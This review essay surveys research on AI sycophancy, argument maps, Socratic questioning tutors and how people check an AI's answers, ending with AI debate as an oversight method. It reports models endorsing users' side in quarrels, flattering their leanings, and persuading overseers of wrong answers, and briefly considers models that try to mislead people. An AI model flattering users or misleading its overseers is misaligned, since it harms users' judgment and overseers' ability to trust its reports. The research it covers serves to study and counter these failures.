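Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People whose model endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose model disapproved. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

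Nobody could check who had been right in these conflicts. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in quarrels where the Reddit forum had blamed the poster, then read a single reply. An endorsing reply left them 1.5 to 2 points more convinced that they were in the right, and so further from the forum's verdict.

None of the three experiments had a neutral model for comparison, so the gap could come from endorsement making people more self-righteous, disapproval making them less so, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as agreement. Their agreeable model is at least realistic, because it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

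The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective, which is like leaving the objections out of an argument map. People still rated these replies as better, trusted the model more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. They often described it as "objective" or "fair".

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed some users for three weeks and report that sycophantic AI changed how they approached their closest relationships (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*). If people come to find their friends tiring by comparison, they may lose the listeners who would have pointed out flaws in their arguments.

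### When agreeable advice moderates

Most specialists expect sycophantic advice to push people further in the direction they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) surveyed 249 researchers for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and 82% predicted this result for the paper's experiment. But the ordinary assistant in that experiment moved people away from the direction they leaned.

The 1,510 American participants each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing $3 with a stranger. For each task, they said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or chatted with an assistant for about three minutes before deciding. The assistant was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The suggested opening message to the assistant included their leaning.

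| | No chat | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the assistant's points that favoured the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary assistant reduced the gap by about a fifth, even though it favoured the user's side. The reduction is smaller, 0.13 rather than 0.22, when the three yes-or-no tasks are scored by how certain people were. The more sycophantic assistant made no detectable difference.

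The ordinary assistant gave about 1.6 points in favour of the user's leaning for every one against, and the more sycophantic assistant gave 3.4. The first would moderate the view of someone like the imaginary supporter of solar power, who began at three to one, and the second would change it little. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that people tend to neglect the considerations against their first idea, and so learn more from hearing them.

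On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary assistant reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations and raised their confidence by 0.14. The more sycophantic version raised confidence further but seemed to reduce errors less, although in some analyses the difference in errors could be due to chance. If that difference is real, sycophancy worsened calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, even without polarising anyone's choices.

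People also found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable. In the other two sets of experiments, people preferred agreement to disagreement, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared agreement with even more of it. Users may want an assistant to take their side without overdoing it. All 54 other models that the researchers tested already gave more points for the user's leaning than against it, though the imbalance has not clearly grown since 2024.

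Estimating a tax bill has little to do with most people's political identity, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects closer to a person's identity. But even on gun control, GPT-4o without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. So far, the evidence that ordinary assistants harden political opinions is weak. The evidence is stronger for personal quarrels, where the harmful model behaved much like the products people use.

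### Examples that prove nothing

Sycophancy can also make it harder to find the right answer. In a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" and try 8, 10, 12. They are told that this set fits, but the actual rule is only that the numbers increase. Because 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, the answer should not make them more confident in their guess. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake.

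In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a rule with help from a chatbot. They compared an ordinary chatbot with versions that gave feedback confirming or disconfirming the person's guess. They predicted that people with the ordinary chatbot would discover the rule less often than those who received disconfirming feedback, while becoming more confident. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the results as evidence that AI may increase confirmation bias on this task.

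A steady supply of examples that agree with the user is worse here than in a decision about investing, because someone can collect any number of them without meeting a reason to reconsider. Beginners may be especially vulnerable, since they are less able to recognize a bad answer. A 2026 paper by Bo and colleagues reports that sycophantic models mislead novices in problem-solving tasks (cited in *OMOUAI*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026).

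### Less arguing back

An assistant that disagrees has one unexpected advantage over a person who disagrees. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were chatting with an AI and others with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's initial position.

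People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own view. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino argues that people therefore see little point in arguing with it. Arguing back would have strengthened their own opinion, because each rebuttal makes a person think of another reason for what she already believes.

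Three variations support this account. The AI's advantage shrank when people heard that it could be persuaded, and also when the researchers asked them to persuade their partner. It disappeared when people received a message they could not answer. The last result fits an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which 801 people read a single reply about a quarrel. The reply affected their judgments by about the same amount whether it was labeled as written by an AI or by a person, although they trusted the supposed AI less.

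Rathje's participants, by contrast, dismissed the chatbots that challenged them as biased. They were discussing gun control or abortion, and many Americans have firm views on these issues and know which side they belong to. Few people have a stake in what time they exercise, so they have little reason to suspect an agenda when a chatbot disagrees with them about it. The studies also made different comparisons, as Tomaino compared an AI opponent with a human one, while Rathje and colleagues compared an AI opponent with an AI ally. People might have found a human stranger who challenged them on gun control even more biased.

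Chatbots that challenged people's views made their attitudes a little less extreme, even when people called the chatbots biased. Larger changes on such subjects may be hard to achieve. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people's convictions stayed partly anchored to their initial opinions even after repeated conversations with AI. Those who were easier to persuade tended to trust AI more and to be more agreeable. They also scored higher on need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, which would be surprising if keen thinkers mainly used their ability to resist opposing arguments.

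The resident's assistant could therefore have some influence if it disagreed with her. But she would probably enjoy the conversation less, and might switch to an assistant that agreed with her.

### "Lay out my argument"

Suppose the resident pastes her speech into an assistant and asks it to lay out her argument. The request is less neutral than it looks, because the assistant has to decide how to fill the gaps in the argument, and she has asked only for her side.

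An assistant that reads her speech literally supplies the doubtful premise about forty-year-old plants. A more generous assistant might write that old plants break down more often and that repairs to this one would cost more than replacing it. That is a better argument, but she never made it. Philosophers recommend this generosity towards opponents because it stops people from attacking a straw man. When someone applies it to her own argument, it can hide the weakness the exercise was supposed to reveal, and she may conclude that she had good reasons all along.

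She may also adopt the reasons as her own. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions supported one answer. Their posts leaned towards that answer, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards. The resident's assistant would push her towards a view she already favoured, so she would have even less reason to resist.

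The missing objections matter just as much. OmouAI, the system that Vasileiou and colleagues describe, shows this in numbers. It turns a discussion about a policy into an argument map and gives every argument a strength from 0 to 1. The policy claim starts at 0.5, and supporting arguments raise it while objections lower it. Suppose the resident's reasons from age and cost each have a strength of 0.5. Under one of the scoring rules the system offers, known as DF-QuAD, their combined support is:

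1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

The claim then moves three-quarters of the way from 0.5 to 1:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875

Now add one objection with a strength of 0.5, that the city would burn coal instead. The rule subtracts it from the support:

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.625

A second objection of the same strength would bring the claim back to 0.5. The resident's own reasons are the same in all three maps, so the first map's high score comes entirely from what it leaves out.

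OmouAI is designed to prevent this by letting users add simulated participants, including a devil's advocate that only attacks. But the user chooses the participants, and the starting strength of her arguments depends on how confident she says she is. An overconfident user who adds only allies would get a flattering score. Vasileiou and colleagues present the design without testing it on users, so it is unclear whether people would choose the devil's advocate or listen to it.

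The experiments on sycophancy give reason to expect that a one-sided map would harden opinions, because selected facts did so for gun control and an assistant's moderating effect disappeared as its points became more one-sided. But none of them had a model break down a person's own argument. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign people to receive a literal map of what they wrote, a generous map that fills in the gaps, or a generous map with the strongest objections added. They would measure belief before and after, and ask everyone which premises they had held before seeing the map. If people who saw the generous map became more certain and said they had already held the premises the assistant added, the assistant would have given them new arguments while appearing only to describe their own.

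## Assistants that question the user's argument

If an assistant gives the resident a list of objections, she can only accept or reject them. It could instead ask about the gap in her argument, such as whether every nuclear plant should close after forty years, and let her find the objection herself.

### A flaw put as a question

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach as "AI-framed questioning". The study's 204 participants judged whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. Some received no feedback, some an AI's verdict with an explanation, and some the relevant information as a question.

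Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, reproduces one example. The statement is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, and the evidence is that Britain repealed its 2010 equality bill. The AI asks whether the failure of one British bill means that no other government action could succeed. A direct explanation of the same flaw would say that the argument is invalid because it generalises from a single bill. (The evidence is also false, since the bill became law and Britain has kept it, but the question concerns only the logic.)

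People who received questions were better at recognising flawed statements than people who received explanations or no feedback. This is surprising because the AI in the experiment was always correct. Anyone who accepted its verdicts would have made no mistakes, so some people must have ignored or rejected the explanations. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that the questions also made people more eager to check other sources.

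The AI in the experiment never made a mistake, so the results don't show how people respond to a question based on one. Another limitation is that the reported advantage was for flawed statements. A question that begins "does it follow that" suggests that it doesn't, so the questions may simply have made people more suspicious of every argument. Critics raised the same objection to the *Bad News* game.

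### Questions people can't answer

A later experiment found no benefit from questions. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims as true or false. After a first answer, participants could request advice, which came in one of eight styles, and then revise their answer. One claim was that Phil Knight founded the shoe company ASICS. Advice in the direct style gave the key fact, which here would be that Knight co-founded Nike. In the Socratic style, the advice was a question: "How are Nike and ASICS connected?"

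Across all eight styles, accuracy rose from 56% to 72%. A step-by-step explanation raised it by about 22 percentage points, and the direct fact also produced a clear gain. The Socratic questions produced no detectable gain, although people spent 18 seconds longer on each claim than with the direct fact. When people changed their answers, about 78% of the changes moved towards the truth after the direct fact, compared with about 53% after a Socratic question, which is little better than chance. People still became more confident after the questions, so their calibration probably got worse.

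Even deliberately silly advice did better. One style surrounded the facts with absurdities, such as the claim that noble gases are "generous" members of high society, and raised accuracy by 18 points. The advice still contained the correct information, and the absurdities may have made people read more carefully.

Each style had only five claims, and no claim appeared in more than one style, so the Socratic questions may have been attached to unusually hard claims. Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory. Still, the two experiments are easy to reconcile, because the question about the British bill lets a reader see that one failure proves little, while a reader who doesn't know who founded ASICS can't work it out by reflecting. Chip, the chatbot that questioned conspiracy believers without giving them any facts, had the same limitation.

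This matters for proposals to use questions in oversight. *Questions* (2025) classifies Socratic questions for a "reflection machine", which would question people making decisions with an AI's help. One aim is to support the human oversight that the European AI Act requires. An official who has the case file could use such questions to find a gap in the AI's reasoning, but one who has only the AI's recommendation would lack the information to do so, like someone wondering about ASICS.

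Questions that do carry information can also mislead, and another of the eight styles was meant to do so. For the false claim that the series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles, the question was whether the series wouldn't be filmed in Hollywood, given that the production company works mainly there. The resident's question about Chernobyl works in much the same way.

### From an essay to a single question

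These experiments concerned other people's claims. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, describe MAIKE, a chatbot that questions secondary school students about arguments of their own. Each time a student submits a draft, the system goes through these steps:

1. A language model tags the parts of the argument as the main position, claims, premises or opposing points. It labels each part strong or weak and picks out the two weakest.
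2. The model also rates the essay as a whole for logic, persuasiveness and fairness to other positions.
3. Four question generators write a pool of eight critical questions. One generator works from the weak parts, and each of the others works from one of the three ratings.
4. A separate prompt selects one question. It gives priority to questions that address a weakness the model found, and then to those the student can answer without research.
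5. In "Think" mode, the chatbot asks this question and follows up on the student's replies.
6. In "Write" mode, it helps the student plan a change to the essay, and the student writes the new text.

The chatbot then moves to another question from the pool. Students can edit and resubmit at any time, and the system then compares the two drafts and starts again.

The software works out the structure of the argument but shows students only a question based on it, never the tags, labels or ratings. The chatbot's instructions forbid it from giving answers, sample arguments or wording for the essay, and it does not check facts.

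In an invented example of how MAIKE should work, a student writes that AI makes learning easier because it gives answers quickly, and that getting the right answer means we have learned. MAIKE asks how a right answer shows that someone has learned. The student realises that she might only have copied the answer, and adds that a learner should be able to explain it and solve a similar problem without AI.

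Because the analysis is hidden, students can't check it. If the model labels a sound premise weak, the student will get a question about a problem that doesn't exist, and may weaken a good argument by trying to fix it. Favero and colleagues acknowledge that students can't tell a well-aimed question from a misdirected one.

### One essay at four Swiss schools

In June and July 2026, 65 students at four Swiss schools wrote an essay on the question "Does using AI change what it means to learn?" They had about half an hour to write a first draft alone and about an hour to revise it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to MAIKE or to a simpler chatbot with the same language model, the same Think and Write modes and the same ban on supplying answers or text. Only MAIKE analysed the essay and built a pool of questions. The study therefore tests the effect of these two features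 more than the effect of questioning students.

Three students barely attempted the task. Among the other 62, the results were:

| | MAIKE (30 students) | Simpler chatbot (32 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Total essay score rose | 40% | 41% |
| Total essay score fell | 0% | 9% |
| Score for logic rose | 17% | 34% |
| Messages that discussed ideas | 56% | 44% |

Students with MAIKE spent more of their messages on claims, reasons and examples, and fewer on matters such as wording. Even that difference could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Students with the simpler chatbot improved more often on logic, although MAIKE's analysis should have helped most with that.

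The groups were too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good. The true difference in the share of students who improved could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction. The study also doesn't show that either chatbot helped, because no group revised without one, and some students would have improved their essays with an extra hour anyway.

Favero and colleagues put more weight on how students moved between talking and editing. Among MAIKE users, those who more often followed a message about ideas with a substantive edit tended to improve more (correlation 0.49). With the simpler chatbot, the correlation was −0.14. Among MAIKE users, improvement was almost unrelated to the number of messages about ideas (0.05) or the number of substantive edits (0.08).

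It makes sense that discussing an idea improves an essay only if the student then uses it. Favero and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 students in which about half made no changes after feedback from an AI. But the correlation of 0.49 comes from 30 students and is one of 13 the researchers examined. More capable students may both edit after discussions and improve more. The measure also counts any edit that follows a message about ideas, even if the edit was about something else.

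The study's most disappointing gap is that it can't show whether an hour of critical questions made students any fairer to people who disagree with them. Two teachers scored the essays, and both scored the same sample of 20 so that the researchers could compare their judgments. They agreed no more than chance would predict on whether an essay dealt fairly with other positions, so the researchers dropped that score. They dropped the score for evidence for the same reason. The study also measured only one essay, written with help, and the mapping courses suggest that lasting skill takes far more practice and feedback than that.

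### Showing writers their own mistakes

*Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a writing tool with two versions. The first highlights an essay's main claim, lets the writer click through the reasons beneath it, and marks faulty inferences in red, with explanations. The second is a chatbot that asks about one inference at a time. Once the writer has described the problem in her own words, the chatbot adds a comment to the text reminding her what she wants to change.

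Both versions rely on the same analysis by a language model, which separates independent reasons from reasons that support a claim only in combination. The Princeton students often got this distinction wrong. On 100 essays, the links the model found between claims and premises overlapped 91.2% with those marked by human annotators. On 100 pairs of sentences, it was 87% accurate at judging whether one sentence followed from the other.

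An accuracy of 87% sounds high, but an essay contains many inferences. If the tool were equally accurate on each of ten inferences and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong verdict would be:

1 − 0.87¹⁰ = 0.75, or 75%.

Like MAIKE, the chatbot gives its user only a question, whereas a writer who sees a red mark and its explanation can decide that the tool is wrong.

The tool also has the model assume the evidence is true when judging an inference. The resident's argument from age would therefore pass once she stated her premise about forty-year-old plants, and the check would give her no reason to question that premise.

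Only seven people tried the tool, three with the display and four with the chatbot. The display's users appreciated its clarity, but one found it "quite complex". One chatbot user said it let them think for themselves, and another complained that it asked about something the next sentences already answered. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that showing the full structure may increase mental effort, whereas Cullen and Sharma think maps reduce it. One user's remark isn't enough evidence to tell who is right, and the two displays also had different uses. The border wall map laid out a finished argument, while this one marks up a draft its reader is still writing.

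### Tutors for second-language writers

According to Favero and colleagues' summary, two other studies report clearer benefits from Socratic tutors. Wang (2026) studied students writing argumentative essays in a second language, comparing a tutor that only asked questions with ordinary feedback from teachers and classmates. Students with the tutor improved more in using evidence and addressing counterarguments, but not in stance. The tutor's questions came from a fixed list, so the benefit, if real, did not require anything like MAIKE's analysis of each essay. However, the study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed from the start. Better coverage of counterarguments is also not necessarily a sign of fairness, as the essays in Wolfe and Britt's study showed.

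Namaziandost and Teng (2026) compared a Socratic chatbot with a generic one and with no AI, among people learning English. The Socratic group gained more in critical thinking and argumentation. The choice of comparison may explain why this seems to conflict with the Swiss result. MAIKE was compared with another restrained tutor, while Namaziandost and Teng's generic chatbot may have readily supplied arguments, giving its users less reason to think of their own.

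A tutor can also improve students' skills even when the work they do with it is worse than what they would produce with a chatbot that gives answers. *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (Degen, 2025) describes a planned semester-long study to test this with about 80 trainee biology teachers in Germany. They would develop research questions with either a Socratic tutor or an ordinary chatbot, then write one about a new topic. Degen predicted that experts would rate the Socratic group's assisted questions lower than the other group's, but that the Socratic group would do better on the new topic. If so, a trial that scored only the assisted work would favour the tool that taught less.

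### Provocations

Some designers want AI to interrupt people's thinking, in ordinary work as well as in school, with "provocations" such as requests to justify an assumption or consider an alternative. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. ArtBot discusses paintings and might ask whether a user's interpretation changes after learning that the artist worked during a revolution. Privy helps developers look for privacy risks in a planned AI product and presents possible remedies as questions. Both require users to write down their own thoughts before giving more help.

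Unlike a bare "Why?", the question about the revolution gives the viewer a new fact to think about. Von Davier and colleagues suspect that general questions like "Why?" would have led to less reflection, though they did not test this. Their guess fits the experiments on explanation, in which asking people why they held a position had very little effect.

The tests were small, with 13 people for ArtBot and 12 for the AI version of Privy. Some users paused to think, and some said the questions raised points they had not considered. Others were frustrated because they expected answers. Experts sometimes found the questions condescending, while beginners sometimes treated the system as an expert and may have given its suggestions too much weight. The questions are meant to make users think for themselves, but beginners may accept whatever a question implies.

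Frustrating users would be a problem for any developer who relied on their ratings. Participants in a study by Sabouri and colleagues disliked styles that asked questions, and one wanted advice with "no questions after". They most liked a style designed to distract them with side details, though it didn't significantly improve accuracy.

### Arguing about a new phone

Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, go further and propose that language models should argue with their users by design. Their example is a child who wants to persuade their parents to buy a new smartphone. In April 2025, ChatGPT gave a strategy that included stressing practical benefits and finding the right moment, and offered to help write a speech. It did not ask how old the child was or why they wanted the phone. When the researchers asked instead whether a child should buy a new iPhone,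 ChatGPT said it depended on the child's maturity and the family's finances, among other things. The first answer is like the help the resident gets from an assistant that takes her side.

Musi and colleagues propose four "reasonable parrots" as an alternative. The name plays on "stochastic parrots", a critical term for language models that repeat patterns in text without understanding them. A reasonable parrot should offer arguments that fit the situation, support its claims with evidence and keep the discussion open. The Socratic parrot questions the user's starting assumptions, the Cynical parrot rebuts, the Eclectic parrot offers other perspectives, and the Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies.

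In sample conversations with three models, the child explains that all their friends have new phones. With Claude 3.7, the Eclectic parrot says that the parents might respond better to functional reasons and asks whether the old phone has slowed down. The Aristotelian parrot then calls the child's reason an "appeal to popularity". With GPT-4 Turbo, the Eclectic parrot suggests that practical benefits might make "a stronger case". Every parrot did its job, but the child's original reason was weak but honest, and the advice they got was about which reason will persuade their parents. The child did ask for help with persuasion, but the conversation was meant to make them think about whether they needed the phone.

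Musi and colleagues did not try the parrots on users, so their proposal can't show whether a real child would want the phone less or just ask for it more skilfully. None of the experiments with questioning tools reports whether the questions changed a belief that users held and were arguing for. Danry and colleagues report how well people judged arguments that the researchers supplied, and Favero and colleagues scored essays. Namaziandost and Teng found gains in "epistemic beliefs", which are beliefs about knowledge itself, such as whether it is certain, rather than opinions on a topic.

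Sabouri and colleagues came closest, since they recorded what people thought before and after the advice. But they asked about things few people care about, such as who founded ASICS. The Swiss students had more at stake in their question, which was whether AI changes what it means to learn. If the researchers had asked each student for a one-line answer and a confidence rating before and after the chat, they could have compared any change of mind with the change in the student's essay score.

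## People judging an AI's answer with its argument laid out

Suppose the resident asks an assistant whether the nuclear plant could run safely for another ten years, and the assistant answers yes and gives reasons. She is now judging the assistant's argument, and she needs to accept the answer if it is right and reject it if it is wrong, without knowing beforehand which it is.

A rationale is a model's explanation for its answer. Oversight means checking an AI system's outputs and deciding whether to accept, correct or reject them. Overseers need to be selective, because accepting everything adds nothing and rejecting everything wastes the model. Calibration here means relying on an AI about as much as its record justifies. Most experiments on this use questions with right answers, so they can measure accuracy, which the studies of political opinion rarely could.

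### A rationale drawn as a map

Models usually write rationales as paragraphs. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that draws these rationales as argument maps. Ten people tried an early version and complained that the boxes held whole sentences, so they still had to read everything. They wanted shorter text, fewer boxes, and colours to show what counted for or against an answer.

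In the finished program, GPT-5.4 takes a question and an answer and maps the argument from premises through intermediate conclusions to a final one. It labels each link as support or objection and shortens each statement to a phrase. Readers can hover over a box to see the full sentence, and they can open or close branches. In one kind of puzzle, the task is to work out when a person could have gone to the park, given what they did at various hours. The map shows the hours when the person was busy, then the answers those hours rule out, and finally the only free slot.

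The researchers randomly assigned 204 Americans to see rationales as maps or as text. They also randomly assigned them to either logic puzzles in words or picture puzzles, which involve finding the missing piece of a grid of shapes. The text contained the same statements as the map, arranged under headings and bullet points. Each person worked on five easy and ten hard puzzles. They answered each one alone, then read a rationale and could change their answer. Five of the 15 rationales argued for a wrong answer.

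| Effect of maps compared with text | Logic puzzles | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong answer | −14.4 percentage points | No clear change |
| Rejected a right answer | No clear change | +18.6 percentage points |
| Gave the right answer when the rationale was wrong | +12.7 percentage points | −23.3 percentage points |
| Satisfaction (rating) | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Effort (rating) | +0.53 | +0.94 |

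On the logic puzzles, maps helped people catch bad arguments. The benefit was larger on the hard puzzles, where people with maps followed wrong answers 20 percentage points less often. It was undetectable on the easy ones, but only one easy puzzle had a wrong rationale, so this is weak evidence that maps don't help there.

Good calibration means accepting right answers as well as rejecting wrong ones. On hard logic puzzles, the share of answers people judged correctly was only 5.7 percentage points higher with maps, a difference that could be chance. The figures imply that people with maps also rejected right answers about 4 points more often. That increase could be chance too, but if it is real, the value of a map depends on how often the model is wrong. In the experiment, four of the ten hard rationales were wrong. At that rate, people with maps would reject about 8 extra wrong answers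 and 2 extra right ones per 100 puzzles. If only 10 of the 100 rationales were wrong, they would reject 2 extra wrong answers and more than 3 extra right ones, so people would do better with the text.

On the picture puzzles, the map describes shapes in words, and readers have to match the words to the picture again. Wang and colleagues think the map gave people a false sense of understanding, which made flawed reasoning look credible. That would explain why people liked the maps and spent less time on each puzzle (28 seconds compared with 37). But it doesn't explain why they rejected more right answers. People who skimmed a confusing map and stuck to a mistaken first answer would produce the same figures.

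For both kinds of puzzle, people preferred the format they did worse with, so a developer who relied on user ratings would pick the worse format each time. People also found the maps more work on both kinds. This supports Hugenroth and colleagues' suspicion that showing the full structure adds mental effort, and counts against Cullen and Sharma's hope that it reduces it. On the logic puzzles, the benefit appeared mainly among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

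### Checking an answer that is usually right

Participants in the Graphionale experiment had no information about how reliable the model was. Overseers usually have some idea of this, and knowing that a model is right most of the time may lead them to overlook its mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies, reported in *Confirmation bias*.

In the first, 192 people each answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People stated how likely they thought each answer was, questioned the model GPT-3.5 about it, and then gave a final probability. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Before the conversation, half of them read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. The researchers had asked the model every question in advance, and its guess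 was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

People who had read both arguments moved towards the model's guess by 1.07 in log odds, compared with 1.60 for everyone else. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1.07 multiplies the odds by 2.9 and adding 1.60 multiplies them by 5. For someone who began at even odds, that gives:

With both arguments: 1 × 2.9 = 2.9, or odds of 2.9 to 1, a probability of 74%.

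Without them: 1 × 5 = 5, or odds of 5 to 1, a probability of 83%.

Moving less is an improvement only if the guess is wrong. Across both groups, people moved by 1.51 when the guess was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would go to 82% after a right guess and 69% after a wrong one, so people could partly tell the two apart, but wrong guesses still persuaded them. Reading both arguments did not detectably widen that difference. In an unplanned analysis, it did make people more accurate on the questions where the guess was wrong.

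Overall accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. People who had read both arguments ended at 73% and the others at 69%, a gap that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%, so the arguments at best brought people to about the score they would have had by accepting all its guesses. Their probabilities were also less well calibrated, because agreeing confidently works well when a model is right three times out of four.

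When people answered correctly despite a wrong guess from the model, they had often noticed that the model contradicted itself. In 20 of the 72 cases, though, the model's argument had switched to supporting the right answer. Neither would help people correct a model whose mistakes were consistent.

People in the second study had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain each worked on 48 questions from the same fields. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. For a question about the best Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", the list included looking up the words that GPT-4 had translated as "cry" and "scream".

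The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. They moved just as far towards wrong answers as the others did, and less far towards right ones. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested checks were likely to be useful, so better suggestions might have helped.

More worryingly, doing the research made people in both groups more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people gained confidence whenever they confirmed any part of the answer. A wrong answer about contract law, for example, can contain several true statements that a search will confirm. Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI's answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers, though two others scored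 close to chance.

### Answering before the AI does

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick acceptance to make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists for this purpose. In medicine, a doctor may also have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. The paper also describes an experiment that applied the "consider the opposite" technique to AI by making people consider why its suggestion might be wrong. They relied on bad suggestions less than people who saw ordinary explanations did. The most effective measures were often the ones people found most frustrating.

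*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, for single decisions, cognitive forcing reduces uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study in which three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of an AI's recommendations on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, especially on those who dislike effortful thinking. Maps have the same limitation, so both may be least useful to the people who most need help.

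Everyone in the Graphionale and Recchia experiments answered before seeing the model's reasoning, and many still followed it when it was wrong. Committing to an answer first clearly isn't enough to prevent this. Because no group saw the AI's answer first, we can't tell how much worse people would have done without committing.

The effort of checking may matter more. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's work took less effort than doing the task alone. This fits the results for maps. In a hard logic puzzle about the order of seven objects, finding the faulty step in a chain is easier than starting again, whereas a picture puzzle requires the reader to study the picture either way. Checking a lawyerly answer about evidence takes about as much research as answering the question.

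It may also help to leave out the AI's conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested ways of helping people check whether an AI's statements were factually correct. People relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. For the resident, this would mean seeing the inspection reports without the "yes".

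Over-reliance matters most on the questions that are hardest for a model, because a company would pass those to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

### Two AIs instead of one

A single model has little incentive to raise the best objections to its own answer. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having a second model raise them. In this method, called AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI advisor argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points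 out that everyday use of AI resembles consultancy, because a person decides whether to accept a single model's answer.

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

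In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks work, before and after three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI advisor. All the AIs were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources.

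| Correct judgments, before and after | Debate | Single advisor |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. Its advantage over the single advisor was clear only among people with mainstream views, because the advisor often talked them out of correct answers. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates.

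The size of the advantage depends on how often the advisor is wrong. The detailed results imply that judges were right about 84% of the time with a correct advisor and 37% with an incorrect one. If people treated a more reliable advisor in the same way, one that was right 75% of the time, like the models in Recchia and colleagues' studies, would produce:

0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% = 72%

That is slightly better than debate. Recchia and colleagues also said they knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten a modern model that just argues for the answer it would give anyway. Supporters of debate can reply that oversight exists partly for models that try to mislead people. For such a model, the 37% is the relevant figure, and debate looks much safer.

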